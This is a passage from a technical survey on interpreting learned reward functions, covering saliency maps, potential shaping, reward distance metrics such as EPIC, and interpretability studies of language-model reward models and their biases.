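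They were much less useful for predicting how well a policy would learn. The researchers trained policies for 10 million steps on each reward and measured the true return:

| Game | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 |

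Hiding the score lowered the return from the learned reward by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout, although the maps would lead a reader to expect a ruined reward in Seaquest and no difference in Breakout. Hiding the score also lowered the returns of policies trained on the true reward, by 47% in Seaquest and 28% in Breakout, so something other than the reward model must be involved. The policies may have used the score display themselves, or results may vary between training runs, which can't be ruled out because the table gives no error ranges.

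Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score when testing reward learning on Atari. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had already replaced it with a black area for this reason. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) hid the score and Seaquest's oxygen meter, then drew occlusion maps of rewards learned from ranked demonstrations. Its Seaquest map highlighted the submarine and nearby enemies. These maps predate those of Michaud and colleagues, who believed their work was the first to apply neural-network interpretability to reward functions.

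The earlier work concluded that its networks seemed to have learned relevant features, but it didn't test this by changing the game. In Space Invaders, its model gave the highest reward to a screen with no aliens, and the map highlighted the protective barriers. The absence of aliens may have raised the predicted reward, but masking can't show that, and a viewer could easily read the map as showing a reward for protecting the barriers.

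### How potential shaping changes the map

A saliency map can describe a reward model's output perfectly and still mislead a reader about behaviour. Suppose a state has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the reward is the new value of $x_1$, so $R = x_1'$. Add potential shaping with $\Phi = 5x_2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$:

$$R_{\text{shaped}} = x_1' + 0.9 \cdot 5x_2' - 5x_2 = x_1' + 4.5x_2' - 5x_2$$

The gradients are 1 for $x_1'$, 4.5 for $x_2'$ and −5 for $x_2$. About 90% of the total saliency is now on the second feature. This is faithful to the function, since changing $x_2$ changes its output.

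To see why the best behaviour stays the same, add up the shaping terms over $T$ steps, discounting each one. The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $x_2$ goes from 2 to 3 to 1, the shaping adds 3.5 on the first step and −10.5 on the second. Discounting changes the second amount to −9.45, so the total is −5.95. The formula gives the same answer, $0.81 \cdot 5 - 10$. As the number of steps grows, the first term shrinks towards zero as long as $\Phi$ is bounded, and the total approaches −10 whatever the agent does. The agent can't change its starting state, so shaping gives it no reason to act differently. If episodes can end, this result also requires the potential to be zero in the final state.

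Shaping can also move saliency from one frame to the other without changing which policies are optimal. With $\Phi = x_1$, the reward $R = x_1$ becomes $0.9x_1'$, so saliency moves from the old state to the new one. In the gridworld, saliency on $s'$ alone was therefore a reason to investigate further, but it did not show that the reward was wrong.

Multiplying a reward by 100 makes every gradient 100 times larger without changing the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the two best states may barely change the map but send the agent to the wrong state. Michaud and colleagues concluded that interpreting reward models requires methods that distinguish changes that affect behaviour from those that don't.

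### Simplifying a reward before drawing it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed to replace a learned reward with the simplest equivalent one before visualizing it. This needs a definition of "equivalent" and a measure of "simple". They treated two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping, which means that the simplified reward has the same best policies in any environment, even one with different physics. For a measure of simplicity $J$, where lower is simpler, the method solves

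$$\min_{\Phi} \; J(r'), \qquad r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In small grids, $\Phi$ is a table with one number per state. In larger environments, it is a small neural network or sometimes a linear function. Gradient descent adjusts $\Phi$ but not the reward model, so the method needs only the model's outputs and works for any type of reward model.

They tried two measures of simplicity:

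$$J_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}\,f(r_t), \qquad J_{\text{smooth}} = \mathbb{E}\,f(r_t - r_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $f(x)$ is either $|x|$ or $\log(1 + |x|)$. The sparse measure favours rewards that are zero on most transitions, so a reader has few to examine. The smooth measure favours rewards that change little from one step to the next, so a reader can follow the trend. No single measure covers every way in which a reward can be easy to understand, so Jenner and Gleave suggest showing readers several versions.

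They first tested the method on 10-by-10 grids, which are small enough to plot every possible transition. One reward gave 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere, and the other favoured a diagonal path to the goal. Shaping these rewards with the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers hid these patterns. In each case, preprocessing recovered a reward close to the original.

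Learned reward functions were harder to interpret. The researchers trained some reward models on artificial preferences and used an adversarial method called AIRL to train others on expert demonstrations. For the preference-trained models, preprocessing often made the goal somewhat easier to see, but the plots remained very noisy. The AIRL rewards were even further from the true reward, and no shaping could correct them.

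In the mountain car task, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, preprocessing made the learned rewards noticeably simpler but left some noise. Jenner and Gleave think this noise reflects real errors in the learned rewards, because preprocessing had produced clean results from shaped versions of the true reward. Their explanation is plausible, but preprocessing recovered the true reward exactly only for the two linear potentials they tried. With a more complex potential, it simplified the reward without fully recovering it, so some of the remaining noise could also be shaping that preprocessing failed to remove.

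The evidence is a set of plots that readers can compare by eye. The researchers did not test whether the simplified rewards helped people find more faults, and they did not combine preprocessing with saliency maps.

The choice of measure would affect such maps. For example, if the unshaped reward is $x_1'$, and $x_1$ is a position of about 1 that changes by only 0.02 per step, shaping with $\Phi = 10x_1$ gives the equivalent reward $10(x_1' - x_1)$. Its average size is about 0.2 instead of 1, so it would score better on the sparse measure. The method would then replace a simple reward for position with a reward for progress, whose gradients are 10 for $x_1'$ and −10 for $x_1$.

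Jenner and Gleave suggest making the gradients sparse instead if the reader will see a saliency map. In the shaped example above, the sizes of the gradients add up to 10.5. Adding a potential of $-5x_2$ cancels the shaping and reduces the total to 1, all of it on $x_1'$. The progress version totals 20, so this measure would rule it out.

This definition of equivalence has two problems. Shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it can make that policy easier or harder to learn, so an agent may behave differently when trained on two "equivalent" rewards. The definition can also be too strict. If the environment will never change, more rewards lead to the same best behaviour than the definition allows, and a wider search might find a simpler reward.

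### A distance between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues remove shaping with a formula instead of a search. Their method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and $A$ is a random action. In the shaped example, let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average values of the two features. The terms are then:

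- the reward itself, $x_1' + 4.5x_2' - 5x_2$;
- the first average, $0.9\mu_1 + 4.05\mu_2 - 4.5x_2'$;
- the second average, $-\mu_1 - 4.5\mu_2 + 5x_2$;
- the third average, $-0.9\mu_1 + 0.45\mu_2$.

They add up to $x_1' - \mu_1$, which is also what the formula gives for the unshaped reward. The second feature no longer appears, so a gradient map of the result would highlight only $x_1'$.

EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions and turns it into a distance:

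$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation does not depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by 100 leaves the distance unchanged. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing one reward instead of the other, provided the chosen transitions cover those the best policies would make.

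They tested this in a maze where a simulated point has to get around a wall. They measured each learned reward's distance from the true one on transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of both. They then trained policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
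|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true reward | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward coincided with a good policy in both mazes. The researchers designed another reward, "Mirage", to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random and expert policies rarely or never visit that state, so on their transitions Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. A mixture of the two policies travels further, and its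 transitions reveal the difference.

The AIRL results also show that watching a policy can give false reassurance about the reward learned with it. The policies trained alongside these two rewards did well, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new policies trained on the finished rewards failed. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found similar failures with rewards learned from preferences and recommends testing a reward by training new policies from scratch.

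EPIC's standard form has a weakness with learned rewards because it draws $S$ and $S'$ independently and so evaluates the reward on impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward model's training data contains nothing like this, so its output is likely to be arbitrary. The paper's alternative, DARD, samples next states from a model of the environment, which keeps most of the evaluated transitions close to the training data. In the paper's tests, DARD predicted policy performance better than EPIC did. Using EPIC would make more sense if the environment might change enough to make these transitions possible.

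In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticize EPIC's guarantee because its limit on the loss grows with the size of the reward function, which shaping can inflate without changing the gap between the best and worst policies. They measure the loss relative to that gap and prove that EPIC gives no useful limit on this relative loss. Their own family of distances does limit it, so a small distance means that the possible loss is small. In 49,152 comparisons on small random environments, one of these distances correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. On a simulated robot arm, noise made the estimated distance between a reward and its own shaped version 0.90 instead of 0, but the method still ranked the rewards sensibly.

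All these distances compare two reward functions, so they can't show whether a learned reward matches what people want when nobody can specify that as a reward function. Gleave and colleagues suggest using EPIC to group reward models trained in different ways. If several are close together, an engineer could study one in detail and apply the findings to the others, though they could all share a mistake.

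### A small gradient that made an arm spin

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, applied the gradient maps to rewards learned from preferences. A program generated the preferences from a known true reward, so these were still not human judgments. The tasks were to move a simulated arm's tip to a target, feed a person with a spoon and scratch an itch. With 52,326 comparisons per task, the reward models predicted new preferences well, but the resulting policies were poor:

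| Task | Accuracy on new preferences | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each learned reward gave the bad policy trained on it a higher score than the good policy, so errors in policy training did not cause the bad policies.

In the reaching task, a small gradient had a large effect on behaviour, the opposite of the shaping example. The arm folded up and spun, but the gradient for its rotation speed was only slightly positive and easy to overlook. Tien and colleagues therefore drew a second map showing how much each input varied during an attempt, and rotation speed varied enormously. For example, with a gradient of 0.1 on a speed that can rise by 50, spinning would add 5 to the reward, while with a gradient of 1 on a distance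 that can shrink by only 0.2, reaching the target would add 0.2.

Removing the inputs that shouldn't affect the reward, including rotation speed, greatly improved the reaching policies. This supports the explanation, although the researchers removed several inputs at once.

In the feeding task, the learned reward depended on which side of the mouth the spoon was on, and it kept increasing as the spoon moved towards the head and then past it. The saliency map showed a nearly constant positive gradient for this input, whereas a correct reward's gradient would turn negative once the spoon was behind the head. Almost every training attempt had approached from the front, so the preferences provided little evidence that the reward should fall as the spoon moved past the head.

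The researchers used these maps to explain failures they could already see. They drew the maps along the trained policy's attempts, and the large range of rotation speeds appeared only in those attempts. An engineer checking the reward before training a policy, as Michaud and colleagues proposed, would not have had those attempts to examine.

EPIC's ranking of learned rewards can also depend on the data used to compute it. Tien and colleagues compared two feeding rewards, one learned from noisy preferences and one from perfect preferences. On the data used to train the rewards, the noisy one was closer to the true reward, with a distance of 0.136 against 0.165. On the states that policies visited during training, the noisy one was farther away, at 0.164 against 0.130. The ranking in the maze study stayed the same across the three main sets of transitions, but the feeding result shows that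 this stability does not hold in general.

### Contrasting one course of action with another

Handmade transitions were the most informative test in the gridworld, but making them takes time and a good guess about what to change. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) automates a related comparison. It shows part of an agent's actual path beside an alternative in which the agent starts in the same state but takes different actions, with the average reward for each. If a car receives 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a viewer may suspect that the reward penalizes swerving. The alternatives come from running the environment, so they contain only possible transitions.

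Their method scores each pair on six criteria:

- the two rewards differ a lot;
- the paths are otherwise similar;
- the pair adds something to those already shown;
- it starts in a state where the policy strongly favours some actions;
- the alternative is one that a policy trained on this reward might plausibly take;
- both paths are short.

One algorithm builds the alternative step by step with a tree search, trying random continuations and keeping the actions that lead to the best pairs. A faster one makes three deviations and then follows the trained policy. A baseline chooses actions at random. On average, the tree search took 14.9 seconds per pair and the faster algorithm took 5.5.

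The researchers tested the explanations on a reward learned with AIRL in a small simulated building, where an agent rescues people and fights a fire. In place of human viewers, they trained a neural network on 800 pairs, described by 46 handmade features such as the average distance from an object, and then had it predict the rewards of new paths. The network predicted best after training on pairs from the tree search and worst after training on random pairs, but the correlation between predicted and actual rewards never exceeded 0.60, so the predictions explained at most 36% of the variance.

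Wehner and colleagues point out that their test doesn't show whether people would learn from the pairs, and that they studied only one reward in one environment. Since the random baseline also used pairs, the test doesn't show that contrasts teach more than the same number of single paths.

Shaping can affect these comparisons too. In the earlier example, suppose two one-step paths start at $x_2 = 2$ and lead to the same $x_1$, but one ends at $x_2 = 3$ and the other at $x_2 = 1$. The shaped rewards differ by 9, and a viewer would conclude that the reward favours a high $x_2$. The alternatives found by the tree search averaged only 2.8 steps, so the end state's potential could account for much of the difference. The shaping would cancel if both paths ended in the same state after the same number of steps and the method compared discounted totals instead of averages.

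*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies counterfactual editing to the reward models of language models by rewriting an answer to remove a feature that may affect its score.

### Readable rewards and better questions

Another option is to learn a reward function that people can read from the start. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward functions as code and improves them by evolutionary search until they fit an expert's demonstrations. An engineer can read and run the code, but it can still reward the wrong thing, because the demonstrations may fit two goals equally well, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end wall in CoinRun.

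*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for such gaps in the demonstrations themselves. A person teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and carry it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person wasn't paying attention to it. The method finds features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them, names them and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

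These targeted requests recovered the intended reward better than random requests or collecting more demonstrations, both in simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm. The method assumes the reward is a weighted sum of listed features, so its requests can't cover anything missing from the list.

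## Searching and decomposing the reward models of language models

Chatbot developers use reward models to teach a language model which answers to give. This kind of reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number as a score for the whole answer. Developers normally build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) with a layer that outputs the score. They then train the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled to show which answer is better.

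### What the training loss leaves open

The usual training objective is the Bradley–Terry loss. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that people choose $y_c$. Scores of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 103 and 102. Adding any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves the loss unchanged, because it cancels:

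$$\big(r(x,y_c) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_r) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

An answer that scores 5 on one prompt may therefore be no better than an answer that scores 3 on another. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt have a fixed meaning. The size of those differences affects the loss, since doubling every score would raise the predicted preference probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

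Like potential shaping, the term $c(x)$ doesn't change which policy is best, because a policy can't choose its prompts. But it can change a saliency map, since a word in the prompt may get high saliency only because it affects $c(x)$. Explaining the difference in reward between two answers avoids this, much as explaining the advantage removes the state value for a game agent.

### Scoring every one-token answer

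Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. They did this with ten leading open reward models, built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3, which have about 256,000 and 128,000 tokens respectively. The table compares two models from the same developer:

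| | Gemma-based model | Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Among the best | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "imagination" |
| Among the worst | Words for rape and murder, "Hitler", racial slurs | Code fragments such as ".assertFalse", "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

Across the ten models, the average score over all tokens ranged from −30.4 to 16.6. Adding the same constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its loss, so a lower average doesn't mean that a model is harsher.

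Christian and colleagues then compared the models with human judgments from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts about 1.8 million times. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely. On average, τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users. Ignoring ties, this means that two models ordered about 22% of pairs differently, and a model and the users about 35%. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models, "Sports bra" in one and the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" in another.

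People and models ranked some items very differently. Out of about 7,500 items, the website's users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The users ranked "Black people" at about 203rd, and the models' average was 6,591st. The users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not, but the pictures seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

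Christian and colleagues suspect that the cause is training meant to make chatbots harmless, in which identity groups may appear mostly in rejected answers. Asking for the worst thing ever helps to distinguish a reward model that treats a group as bad from one that penalizes any mention of it. If the model treated the group as bad, the group's name should score well as an answer. In a search for short answers that one model scored low, "Jews" turned up for both the greatest and the worst thing. That fits a penalty on any mention of the group, though it is one example from one model.

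The study also reports that common words score higher than rare ones, but this result is less consistent. Before the researchers controlled for how positive a word is, the effect was significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". With the control, the count fell to two for "best" and five for "greatest", but rose to eight for "worst". Much of the effect on the positive prompts may come from positive words being more common.

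### Comparison with activation maximization

Unlike activation maximization, this search finds the true maximum rather than a local peak, and it needs no generator or smoothing penalty because every candidate is a valid token. It also ranks all the other tokens, which revealed the low scores for identity groups.

Valid tokens can still fall outside a reward model's training distribution. The model learns mostly from full answers, and few people have compared replies like ".assertFalse" and "homosexuals". A trained policy would also rarely produce such replies, so a strange score at the bottom of the ranking may never affect a chatbot.

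Longer answers have too many possible token combinations to test them all, so Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method from research on attacking chatbots that uses gradients to propose token swaps and keeps the length fixed. On the "greatest thing" prompt, the best single token for the Gemma-based model in the table scored 4.56, while the search found "\*\* LOVE \*\*", which scored 9.05. Double asterisks mark bold text, so this suggests that the model rewards formatting. Longer results were ungrammatical strings of praise and emoji that varied with the starting point. With more tokens to adjust, the search behaved more like activation maximization on images.

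### Llama's freedom and Gemma's love

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" could be an accident of one prompt. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with 54 prompts and two published word lists. One list contains agency words, such as "success" and "skills", and the other contains communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships". On positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On negative prompts, the pattern reversed.

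To find the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and then stayed roughly constant. When they varied the amount of data, closing the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more. Because only the starting model differed, this is much better evidence of the cause than a comparison of published reward models.

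They also compared the language models directly. If training maximizes a reward $r$ while penalizing distance from a starting model $\pi_1$, with $1/\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, the ideal result $\pi_2$ satisfies

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

The published formula has $\beta$ instead of $1/\beta$, which doesn't affect rankings. Any two language models therefore imply a reward that would turn one into the other, again with a free $c(x)$. The largest ratios were for junk tokens that neither model would output, so the researchers multiplied the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. "Freedom" then had the highest score for turning Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, a formatting symbol had the lowest, and "Love" had the second lowest.

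Christian and colleagues infer effects on chatbots from the words that the reward models score highest, not from policies trained on those models. During such training, the penalty for diverging from the starting model could strengthen or weaken these effects.

### SARM: a score that is a sum of features

Token search treats the reward model as a black box. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead build the explanation into the model, which they call SARM. They train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using only the last token of each sentence so that features describe whole sentences. They then discard all later layers, freeze the SAE's encoder, and train the earlier layers and a list of weights on about 80,000 answer pairs. The score is

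$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. For the version built from an 8-billion-parameter model, there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. Each feature's share of the score is exact, with no need for a baseline or an integral.

The feature names are less certain. GPT-4o chose them from passages that activated each feature, and it named one "ethical considerations" even though its passages included a routine offer to answer further questions. Training the earlier layers also changes the frozen encoder's input, so the encoder's features may no longer match those the SAE originally learned.

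To test whether they could control the reward model's scores, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the chosen answers to safety prompts rose, and other scores barely changed. The score is a weighted sum of features, so changing a feature's weight always changes the score wherever that feature is active. The result therefore mainly shows where this feature is active.

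This result doesn't show that the model became better at choosing safe answers. "Everything else" combined the rejected answers to safety prompts with all the answers to other prompts, so a rise in the scores of the rejected safety answers could be hard to see. If the feature detects dangerous requests, a larger weight might add 2 points to both the refusal and the harmful answer without changing which one the model prefers. The gap in score between the chosen and rejected answers to the same prompt would have been a better measure.

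SARM scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model nearly twice its size. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features help accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4o could also find plausible names for the random encoder's features.

### SAFER: finding the pairs that teach safety

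Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, apply an SAE to finished reward models, which they had trained on about 102,000 pairs of answers concerning safety. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are a feature's total activation on chosen and rejected answers, its contrast score is

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, which stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating.

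The top feature's name can mislead. GPT-4o described it as detecting content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, but its contrast score was +0.59, so the feature was at least 3.9 times as active on the chosen answers, normally the safer ones, as on the rejected ones. Perhaps it responds to harmful topics, including in answers that refuse or condemn them.

Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to score each training pair by how strongly it favours safe behaviour. They then flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy on two parts of RewardBench after they had flipped 5% of the labels:

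| Pairs flipped | 1B model, safety | 1B model, chat | 3B model, safety | 3B model, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| Random | 92.84 | 84.08 | 93.92 | 84.64 |
| Selected by reward gap | 77.70 | 57.54 | 81.08 | 54.47 |
| Selected by SAFER | 71.76 | 91.34 | 75.14 | 90.50 |

SAFER caused the largest loss of safety without harming chat, so the features clearly identify pairs that matter for learning safety. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores instead raised safety accuracy to 94.20 and 96.46. These gains are harder to trust, because flipping 0.5% of labels at random also raised the smaller model's accuracy by 0.94 points.

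In all these tests, the researchers changed the training data rather than a feature inside a reward model, so the results don't show that the features affect the score. Turning off the 32 features and scoring the same answers again would test that directly.

### SparseRM and the policies trained with it

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, build a small reward model on a language model that they leave unchanged. They count how often each SAE feature is active on preferred and on rejected answers, and keep the 128 features that most favour each side. They measure how far the answer's last activation points along the direction of each of these 256 features, and a small network turns the 256 numbers into a score. The table shows how often the score picked the right answer when the small network received different inputs:

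| Input, from Gemma-2-9B | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| SAE activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The selected directions beat random ones by only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points, so, as in the random-baseline tests of other SAEs, high accuracy doesn't show that the features are meaningful. Liu and colleagues also don't edit single features to see whether they affect the score, and the small network can combine the 256 numbers in ways that a list of feature names wouldn't explain.

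The main SARM and SAFER experiments study only reward models, but Liu and colleagues also trained policies. A language model wrote a good and a bad answer to each question, and SparseRM discarded any pair in which it scored the bad answer higher. Liu and colleagues then trained the language model on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. On SafeRLHF, the smaller Gemma-2-2B policy had an accuracy of 79.5% with this filter and 73.4% without one. For Gemma-2-9B, accuracy was 79.9% with SparseRM, 78.7% with a filter that used the whole activation, and 78.1% with no filter.

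Accuracy here is the share of test pairs in which the policy gave the better of two existing answers a higher probability, so it doesn't measure the safety of what the policy writes. Liu and colleagues attribute SparseRM's advantage over using the whole activation to features that generalize better to new kinds of answers. But the advantage is only 1.2 percentage points on 1,000 test pairs, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. They also don't report results for policies trained with the random directions, which would show whether the choice of SAE features mattered.

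### When attribution and intervention disagree

Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of their final activations, so researchers can divide it exactly among the layers. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for this purpose, uses the fact that each layer adds the outputs of two components, an attention block $a_\ell$ and a small network $m_\ell$, to a running total that starts with the input $h_0$:

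$$r = w \cdot h_{\text{final}} + b = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_\ell \big(w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell\big) + b$$

Each term is that component's attribution. Nadaf compared these values with the results of patching, which copies one component's activations from the rejected answer into the computation for the preferred one and measures the change in score. Across 64 components, the average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 for one reward model and −0.027 for another. Patching every component took about 30 minutes per pair of answers, so each average covers only three pairs.

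Some disagreement is expected, because attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the score, while patching also counts its effect on later layers. But the patching seems to have problems too. On one pair, patching the first layer's small network changed the score by 30.31, although the average gap between preferred and rejected answers of that type was 6.4. Copying information from a rejected answer should roughly close the gap, but this change was several times larger. The two answers contain different words, so the mixture was probably off-distribution.

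The last layer's small network had the highest attribution, 5.60, but Nadaf reports that patching the late networks had almost no effect. Nadaf explains this by saying that parallel paths compensate for a missing component. That can't explain the result for the last network, because no later component could react to the change. Both results could be right if this network adds about the same amount to both answers. Otherwise, the patch may have missed the final token, where the model computes its score. The experiment is a good reason to check attributions by intervention, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

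### Removing a known bias

Researchers can test a feature more directly if they know in advance what it should detect. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, created 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They looked for SAE features that were consistently more active on the formatted version and set the top ten to zero. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer.

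This is stronger evidence for a named feature than SARM or SAFER provides, because the name came from a controlled comparison and the intervention had the predicted effect. However, the edit also passes the rest of the activation through the SAE, as in the Chronos forecasting study. Sun and colleagues found that reconstruction alone changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 in the layers they used. The 7.3 points therefore reflect both the feature edit and the reconstruction.

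Some biases can be found and removed without an SAE. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) average the final activations separately for answers with and without a property such as wordiness, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then remove that direction from each activation, as Hilton and colleagues did with the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun.

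On school mathematics problems, an older reward model favoured wordy correct answers over short ones, while several newer models had the opposite bias, possibly because their developers had overcorrected. Removing the direction reduced both biases without lowering accuracy. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and the same method made this drop smaller.

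The method worked less well for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth) and for preferring the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that a single direction can't capture these biases because they are closely linked to real signs of quality. *BiasReducer* (2026) tries to separate such properties by applying an SAE-like network to the difference between the activations of two answers. Sparsity alone doesn't determine which feature represents which property, so *BiasReducer* trains selected features to represent length, sycophancy and confidence. *RewardExplainer* uses its explanations to identify possible biases, then builds new training data to correct them.

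A policy trained on a corrected reward may still find other faults to exploit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias at a time shifts optimization pressure to other biases. Nadaf proposes editing a reward model so that it no longer rewards wordiness, training a policy on it, and checking whether the policy's answers still become wordier. Nadaf has not yet run this experiment.
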